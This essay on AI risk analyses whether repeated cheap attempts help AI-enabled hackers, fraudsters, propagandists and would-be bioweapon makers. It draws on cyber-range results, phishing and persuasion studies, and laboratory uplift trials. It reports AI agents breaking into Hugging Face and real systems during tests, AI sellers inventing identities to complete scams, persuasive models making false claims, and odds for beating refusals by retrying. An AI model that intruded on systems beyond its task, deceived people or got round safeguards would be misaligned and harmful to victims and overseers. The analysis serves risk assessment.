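Hacking comes closer than most harmful goals to meeting the five conditions. An AI agent can carry out an attack entirely through a computer, so a new attempt needs no materials or travel. The agent often learns within seconds whether a step has worked, and an attacker who fails at one organisation can try any of the millions of others online. The most doubtful condition is that failures do little to set the attacker back, since that depends on whether anyone is monitoring for attacks. Hacking is also unusually easy to measure, because researchers can let agents attack a simulated network and count how often they succeed.

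### Two simulated networks

The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range that AISI used to compare the prices of attacks, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route for models to find. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten runs. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version later completed it in six of ten. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system range that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten runs.

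The improvement from three successful runs to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in twenty runs between them, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI planted no route in, so a model has to find its own.

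GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished (an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth), at a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer.

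| Range | Model | Successful runs | Success rates compatible with the result | Runs needed for a 95% chance of success, at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 29 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 9 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 4 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 9 |
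| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | above 76% | 1 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | above 78% | 1 |

(The fourth column gives 95% confidence intervals, which are one-sided where every run succeeded.)

### From no successes to nothing but successes

Retries help most when a model's success rate is low but not zero, and none of the three models showed such a rate on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol may still have had a low success rate that the test missed. If it failed all of twelve runs, the number GPT-6.2 Astra was given, its true rate could be as high as 22%, and at that rate another twelve runs would have a 95% chance of including a success. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

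Even on that generous reading, the success rate rose from at most 22% to at least 76% between one model and the next. Compounding over many steps could explain such a jump. On a 32-step attack with no chance to retry a step, lowering the risk of error per step from 4.6% to 0.8% raises the chance of success from 22% to 77%. Something similar may have happened on The Last Ones. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises and GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%, according to gentic.news, but only GPT-5.5 had also completed the whole range, in two of ten runs. (Yellow gives the figure as three.)

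Alternatively, GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked a skill that the network required. AISI found that both Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. More runs could have made up for accumulated errors, but they would not have helped GPT-5.6 Sol if this kind of research was the only way through the range.

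The Astra models probably also did much of their retrying within a single run. In 15 hours, an agent can try one approach, see it fail and move on to another. Failures on this range also had no consequences. The number of complete attempts may therefore matter less as agents get better at recovering from failures.

Once nearly every run succeeds, extra copies mainly save time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Starting all twelve runs together and stopping them when the first one succeeded would have cut the wait from a median of 15 hours to about five. It would have cost roughly $600 if every copy spent money at the same rate.

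The period in which models succeed only occasionally may be short. No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from always failing to always succeeding within about four months. If a model can break into a network once in a hundred tries, defenders should worry about an attacker who tries a hundred times, but they should probably worry more that the next model might succeed far more often.

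### What the range left out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so ordinary users would get much less help. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retries weaken this protection. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting an answer, ten requests would have a 59% chance of getting at least one. But a full attack needs many answers, and every suspicious request gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky.

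Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team, so the results don't show whether the models could have avoided detection on a live network. Suppose a team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the agent and shutting it out. A 42.6-hour run would then have an 11% chance of finishing undetected, and a 15.4-hour run would have a 45% chance. Both Astra models had perfect records on the range, but the faster one would be about four times as likely to succeed against this team.

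A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI compares their position to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. Retries may matter most for getting that foothold. If only 1% of attempts to get in succeed, at most 1% of attempts at the whole attack succeed, however reliable the model is once inside. AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

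The simulated network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways to break in, but also less to search through. AISI regards its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

Twelve runs on one network are also a poor basis for predicting success on others, which requires a test with many targets.

### Targets that still resist

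Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, has a suite of 226 challenges called FrontierCyber. The challenges use real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
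| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are at best a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. This makes it hard to judge whether the Elite challenges are slightly or far beyond GPT-6 Astra's abilities. Irregular concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

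That conclusion seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating of the Astra models as "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results, which mainly concern the ability to plan and carry out a whole attack, support the rating. Irregular's results give less support to the claim that the models can develop exploits for many hardened systems. The term "hardened" covers a wide range of targets, and a model that always gets through one well-built network can still fail against most of the others it meets.

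Repetition still helps on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Irregular's CyScenarioBench contains ten long attack scenarios that require an agent to plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, which is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can keep trying.

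Success also depends on how new the flaws are. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. One possible reason for the gap is that the training data included descriptions of the older flaws. The 39% is probably more relevant to real attacks, because many organisations will not yet have fixed recent flaws. The model also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the set of tasks OpenAI's agents were attempting when they broke into Hugging Face.

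At any given time, the best model can hack some targets without retrying and can't hack others at all. Retries matter most for the targets in between. As models improve, a particular target may soon become easy enough to hack without retries, but an attacker with many possible victims can always look for others that have just come within reach.

### Attacks on real organisations

In real campaigns, attackers can try many targets instead of trying one repeatedly. In the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers broke into only a few of roughly thirty targets. If they succeeded against three, their success rate was about 10% per target, and thirty independent attempts at that rate have a 96% chance of at least one success.

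Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in attacks that use AI since September 2026. Attackers combine software written to test a network's defences with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers. They reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

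The agents the NCSC describes meet several of the argument's conditions. Compared with people who lack these tools, they work faster, search more thoroughly, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. However, none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and the tools offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. This suggests that AI has so far mainly increased the number and speed of attempts, but incident counts can't confirm this because they omit most failed attempts.

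The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. Irregular's tests suggest that stealth has improved more slowly than other skills. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 51% to 52% on short exercises in avoiding detection, and from 85% to 100% on those in finding and exploiting flaws. If this continues, the detection rate may stay high where defenders act on their alerts, even as the success rate per attempt rises.

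AI agents have also got into real systems without anyone intending an attack. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as using exposed login credentials. Such careless security is common, so an agent that checks enough places may not need much skill.

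### Any victim or one particular victim

A long list of targets helps a ransomware gang that would take any company's money, but not a spy who needs one organisation's files. But the spy can wait, because new flaws and models keep appearing and each gives the spy another chance. If every month brings an independent 5% chance that the target becomes vulnerable for long enough to break in, the spy has a 71% chance of succeeding within two years. If faster repairs lower the monthly chance to 1%, the two-year chance falls to 21%.

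A spy can also do most of the retrying in private, by running thousands of searches for flaws on a copy of a program that the target uses. The target has almost no chance of detecting the failed attempts. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that could run commands on the server. Anyone with network access to a vulnerable server could have used the exploit, so one success in private can create an opportunity against many organisations, including the one the spy is targeting.

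An attacker sometimes needs more than one flaw. GPT-6 Astra also found a flaw in the engine of a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, a layer that limits the damage a flaw can do. Against an ordinary browser, an attacker would need another flaw to get past the sandbox. A gang that will accept any victim can look for people or organisations with incomplete defences, but a spy has to deal with whatever defences the target has.

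### Repairs and the British response

Software companies use the same abilities to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. OpenAI also gives a group of approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests, and still monitors how they use it.

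These numbers count fixes, and it is harder to estimate how much those fixes improve safety. A thousand fixes could mean that few flaws remain or that the code contained far more than anyone had thought. It is also unclear how many of those flaws people found with AI. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the surge in discoveries. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but the two findings are compatible because those attacks used familiar weaknesses. The flaws that companies are racing to fix may therefore not yet be causing most of the damage.

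The NCSC expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that autonomous defences are not mature enough to rely on. But the agency says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-driven attacks it has seen.

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency's warning against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards.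 It thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks.

The NCSC's main advice is to disconnect from the internet anything that doesn't need to be there, which leaves an agent fewer places to try. It asks organisations to patch the remaining systems within hours instead of days and to monitor them continuously for signs of a break-in. It says that owners of old, internet-exposed systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor should plan to replace or remove them, and assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside. It also says that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

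Organisations may have little time to do all this. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best ones, and the NCSC expects them to reach similar hacking ability during 2027.

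## Do many small chances add up in persuasion and fraud?

Someone who sends 1,000 messages, each with an independent 0.5% chance of persuading its reader, has a 99% chance of persuading at least one person but will persuade only five on average. One success is enough for an intruder who needs an employee to give away a password, but five extra votes rarely change the result of an election.

### One yes or thousands

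Suppose a campaign is 10,000 votes behind, so it has to win over 5,001 of its opponent's voters. If each conversation has an independent 0.5% chance of switching a vote, the campaign needs about a million conversations. With 900,000 conversations, it would switch 4,500 votes on average and have practically no chance of reaching 5,001, because good and bad luck nearly cancel out over so many conversations. With 1.1 million, it would be practically certain to win.

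So an intruder can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, but a persuasion campaign depends on the average effect of a conversation and the number of people it reaches. A fraudster who wants money is in between, because a single payment is worth having, but the fraud can continue only if the payments cover the cost of all the failed attempts.

### What phishing experiments found

The best-known experiment on AI-written phishing is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). It divided 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, into four groups. Of those sent ordinary scam emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool wrote after researching each recipient online, and 56% when a person helped the tool. Each group had only about 25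 people, so 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The participants had also signed up for what they thought were marketing emails, which may have made them more willing to click.

A later test found a much lower rate. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email. The emails came from shared templates, without research on each recipient, so the lower rate doesn't show that AI got worse at phishing. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more suspicious.

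At 4.5% per email, an intruder who wrote to 101 different people would have a 99% chance of at least one click. But ordinary phishing could already do this. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes one in which 13.3% of 7,225 students clicked on average, and 37.3% did when the email threatened their course registration. At 13.3%, 33 emails are enough for a 99% chance. Any large organisation has more employees than that, so AI can hardly raise an intruder's chance of getting one click there. (A click is also only the start of most break-ins.)

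AI could matter more when few people have the access an intruder wants. If the click rates from the 2024 experiment applied to a minister's five closest aides, ordinary scam emails would have a 47% chance of getting at least one click, and personalised AI emails a 98% chance. Human experts did just as well in that experiment, but they are scarce and expensive.

Evidence from 2026 is weaker because it mostly concerns what people think of phishing emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails based on public social media posts less suspicious than real phishing emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people what they would do with messages they knew were simulated, and cautions that making phishing cheaper does not make every message convincing. Neither study measured clicks, so neither can show how much more often today's models would succeed.

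### The cost of talking to people who never pay

Many frauds require a conversation with the target as well as a click. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that scammers spend most of their effort on these conversations. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies takes up the scammer's time, and most of them back out before paying.

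Let v be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of a conversation with anyone else. Talking to everyone is profitable only if

v > C/(G + C).

If a conversation takes $20 of labour and a victim yields $2,000, at least one person in 101 has to pay for the scammer to break even. If victims are rarer than that, the scammer has to avoid talking to people who won't pay. Herley argues that the absurd stories about Nigerian millions filter these people out, because only the most gullible reply. A more believable email would probably find more victims, but it would also draw so many replies from people who never pay that the scammer would earn less.

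Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Nigerian stories may be common online simply because beginners copy an old format, even though they rarely make money. The inequality holds either way, and AI drastically lowers the success rate a scammer needs. If a conversation costs two cents instead of $20, one payer in about 100,000 is enough. The scammer then has little reason to put doubters off, and people who would have laughed at the Nigerian story may start to receive believable ones.

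Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, measured what such conversations cost. Ten AI models played a seller who offers free garden furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance, a common scam on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. Eight of them went along with the scam in almost every conversation. The simulated buyer paid in 61% of the 1,200 conversations. Running both sides cost about $18 in total, or 1.5 cents per conversation, so a scammer who asks for $35 would cover the cost of the AI if one person in 2,300 paid.

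The 61% is weak evidence about how real people would respond, because the same model also played the buyer and was told to want the furniture. One type of buyer wanted proof that the seller was a real person who could be found, and paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. Some sellers got past this demand by making up a name or phone number. Squire also left out the other things a scammer needs, including a marketplace account that moderators don't delete and a way to move the money.

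Those other steps may limit larger frauds. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance scams, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built their trust over weeks of chat. Senior specialists then took over to extract the money. If AI did all the chatting, a gang could prepare many more targets, but it would still need specialists to extract the money from each one. Insiders said that forced labour was cheaper than AI at the time, though AI prices have fallen a lot since.

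AI may also be better than people at the chatting itself. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human partners 18%. The sample is tiny, and the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who presumably lacked an experienced scammer's skill.

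Herley suggested that defenders could waste scammers' time with decoys who pretend to be interested. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) considers a version in which AI agents play the victims and the scammers' AI tries to screen them out. Wasting scammers' time is less effective when conversation is cheap. At Squire's prices, defenders would need more than 2,300 decoys for every paying victim before the $35 scam lost money. Decoys might be more useful for gathering information, such as which accounts scammers use to receive payments.

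### How far AI conversations move political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

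Averaged across set-ups, a persuasive conversation with an AI moved opinions 9.4 points more than having no such conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which gives little support to the fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting their personal data.

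Filling the conversation with factual claims, many of them false, increased persuasion the most. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. A propagandist who doesn't care about accuracy still has an advantage, because an honest rival has to put effort into checking claims.

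In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, some of them world champions. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, so the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say in a given time.

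The effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A campaign would therefore have to hold most of its conversations shortly before the vote.

Shifts on this scale also don't necessarily change votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 still opposes the policy, and someone who changes their mind about a policy may still vote for the same party. The 0.5% in the earlier example is therefore an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

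The hardest step may be getting people to take part. Conversations in the 2026 experiments had a median length of 14 minutes. At that length, a million conversations would take about 233,000 hours of voters' time, and voters, unlike the study participants, would not be paid. The computing would be cheap by comparison. Both papers express doubt that many people would sit through such conversations outside a study.

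### What real influence operations have achieved

Reports from OpenAI suggest that covert campaigns have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concluded that AI-generated content did not seem to determine how much engagement posts received. The popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI rates influence operations by how far they spread. It put one group, which it calls "Tech and Tariffs", in Category One, meaning it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further.

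In October, OpenAI reported a Russian operation in Latin America, the first Category Five operation it had disrupted (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The operators ran a fake research centre but used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). So mass-produced text does not explain why this operation received the highest rating.

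These ratings measure how far an operation spread, and a widely seen story may still change few minds. Some claims of success also come from the operators, who have a reason to impress their superiors. OpenAI can report only on operations that used its models and got caught, so a campaign that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would not appear in its reports.

OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, also covers an Iranian operation that used fake journalists. Bot Mutiny reports that it placed almost 100 articles. If one editor accepts an article, the propagandist reaches all of that outlet's readers at once, and after a rejection, the propagandist has to do little more than send another email. The propagandist still has to persuade the readers.

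### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that future campaigns could work differently, using "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. One operator might run thousands of such personas across several platforms.

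The main danger they describe is a false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to believe, so a hundred seemingly unrelated accounts making the same claim may persuade someone who would not believe one account repeating it. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N leaves out this effect because it assumes each message is an independent attempt. A swarm could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work best.

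A skeptic can reply that posting more doesn't create more attention. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They blame this partly on the limits of human operators, which AI could remove. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that people's limited attention and existing opinions have long held back mass persuasion, and AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

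Testing which messages change votes is also hard. Votes are secret, and to distinguish a message that switches 0.6% of voters from one that switches 0.5%, a campaign would have to try each on about 86,000 people and find out how they voted (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). A swarm can count likes within minutes, so the campaign could optimise for likes instead, but the most liked message may not be the one that changes the most votes.

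Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. Nobody has yet shown that a swarm changed an election result. But the 2016 campaign is weak evidence that swarms would be ineffective, because its operators could not hold thousands of individual conversations at once.

### Why political attempts succeed or fail together

The example of the million conversations depended on voters reacting independently, but voters talk to one another, so one person who recognises a fake account can warn a whole group. Voters also get tired of the same argument, and later messages may reach only people who have already made up their minds.

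If two opposing campaigns use equally persuasive AI on the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out, even if both hold many conversations. The danger is greater when only one side has the best model or is willing to deceive people.

Exposure can undo a whole influence campaign at once. Suppose each conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing who is behind the campaign. Over 1.1 million conversations, the chance of exposure is 67%. If the scandal loses more votes than the campaign has gained, a bigger campaign could do worse than a smaller one. A fraudster, by contrast, may lose only the account that a victim reports. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some propagandists might even welcome exposure, because it makes people doubt what they read. Someone who only wants to spread distrust has no threshold to reach.

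The five conditions therefore fit fraud much better than elections:

| Condition | Intruder or fraudster | Election campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt above zero | Yes, people click and pay | Probably, but the effect on votes is unknown |
| Attempts differ or learn | Yes, there are many separate targets | Partly, because voters influence one another |
| Failures cost little | Usually, unless a report blocks later attempts | Only until someone exposes the campaign |
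| Attacker can tell what worked | Yes, from a password or payment | Poorly, because votes are secret |
| One success is enough | Yes for an intruder, while a fraudster must also cover costs | No, except in a near tie |

The narrower the margin, the less badly an election fails the last condition. A campaign that is 500 votes behind needs to switch only 251, which takes about 50,000 conversations instead of a million if each has a 0.5% chance of switching a vote. But campaigns seldom know in advance that a race will be this close, so they would have to pay for those conversations in many races where they don't change the result.

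## Do repeated attempts help someone trying to acquire a biological weapon?

Unlike an election campaign, which needs thousands of successes, an attacker with a contagious pathogen needs only one, because a single release could start an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that an epidemic caused by one person or a very small group would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. It is much more doubtful that failures would set the attacker back only a little and that the attacker could tell what worked, because somebody has to do part of the work by hand in a laboratory.

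### Cheap questions and slow experiments

Some of the work is digital, such as asking an AI model a question, drafting a plan or discussing why an experiment failed. These tasks take minutes, and the user can repeat them as often as they like. A physical attempt can take weeks and uses up money and materials, and suppliers, neighbours or the police may notice it. At two months per attempt, a group can make only twelve attempts in two years, while hacking agents can make thousands in a day. If each of the group's twelve attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, the group has about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once.

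Suppose a project has three digital steps, which each succeed on 20% of tries, and two physical stages, which each succeed on 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the group can repeat | Chance that the whole project succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.008% |
| Each digital step, up to ten times | 0.7% |
| Each digital step, without limit | 1% |
| Each digital step without limit, and each physical stage up to three times | 7% |

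Unlimited retries at the digital stages make success 125 times more likely, but they can't raise the chance of success above 1%, which is the chance of getting through both physical stages with one try at each. Allowing three tries at each physical stage raises the chance about another sevenfold, but at two months per try, those attempts can take a year.

But good advice might also make people better at the physical work. If it doubled the success rate of each physical stage to 20%, the ceiling would rise from 1% to 4%. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is over how large this effect is.

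Digital retries also require a way to tell which attempt succeeded. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 tasks that involved adapting published laboratory procedures to new experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, earned 59% of the available credit on an average try and about 75% when only the best of its ten answers to each task counted. Retries helped more when a model's answers were less consistent. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a single try but scored clearly higher after ten.

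The 75% assumes that somebody always picks the best answer, which a novice may be unable to do. The novice could instead test the answers in the laboratory, but the results are hard to interpret. Suppose a novice has ten plans, only one of which is right, and would get the right one to work 10% of the time. When an experiment fails, the chance that its plan was the right one falls only from 10% to 9%. After weeks of work, the novice still doesn't know whether the plan or their technique was at fault.

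Asking a model questions can also expose the user. In September 2026, Anthropic reported it had blocked five worrying uses of Claude for biology (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Running an open-weight model on a private machine avoids this risk, but the physical work remains just as visible.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to produce biological weapons and failed each time. Its biological programme was well funded and was the most extensive outside any government, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. The cult eventually turned to nerve gas instead, and killed more than a dozen people by releasing it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) investigated the cult's chemical and biological programmes, partly through interviews with members on death row.

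Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, blamed a lack of practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports him saying that people need "a hands-on feel" for growing bacteria, whereas someone with suitable training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, also stresses skills that people acquire only through practice. Critics reply that much of the evidence for this view comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory procedures have become simpler since.

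The police did little to limit Aum's retries. The cult began its biological work in 1990, and the police didn't raid its premises until after the subway attack about five years later. An attacker with any chance of success per attempt will eventually succeed if they keep trying and nobody stops them, but Aum gave up on biological weapons before it succeeded.

It is unclear whether more attempts would have helped Aum. A handful of failures can't show that the cult was unable to succeed, but if the same missing skill caused all of them, more attempts would have achieved little. AI might have supplied the expert advice that Aum lacked, but the cult had its own scientists, and they did not overcome the problem.

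### Novices with AI in a real laboratory

AI models do very well on tests of biological knowledge. METR recounts that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. But scores depend heavily on test format. *LABBench2* (2026) made an earlier set of biology questions more realistic, for example by requiring written answers, and models' accuracy fell by 26% to 46%.

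*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of physical laboratory work, a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some safeguards turned off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they could attempt each one as often as they liked.

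Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Participants had eight weeks to retry, so the success rate for a single attempt must have been lower. Within the AI group, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which Hong and colleagues checked this. The estimate is imprecise, but it provides no evidence that asking more questions made up for a lack of skill.

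AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group. They also finished about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

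With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial gave participants a working laboratory and let them do the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and join all the steps together, though they might have much longer than the trial's eight weeks.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which 12 of the 77 people had completed. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their final attempt, and that the models had often given wrong advice. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people got the planning right, which would have meant that most of them failed at the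 physical work.

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, better advice might have roughly doubled the success rate on this task, although more than half of the people who received it would have failed.

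### Will better models remove the bottleneck?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. A trial of mid-2025 models is therefore weak evidence about what today's models can do, although the physical work has not become easier.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people overestimate the physical barrier too. They estimate that basic manual techniques take weeks of unsupervised practice to learn, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to harm need only basic skills. The trial gives this view mixed support. Novices were much better at growing cells than the researchers expected, even without AI, but much worse at completing all three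 core tasks.

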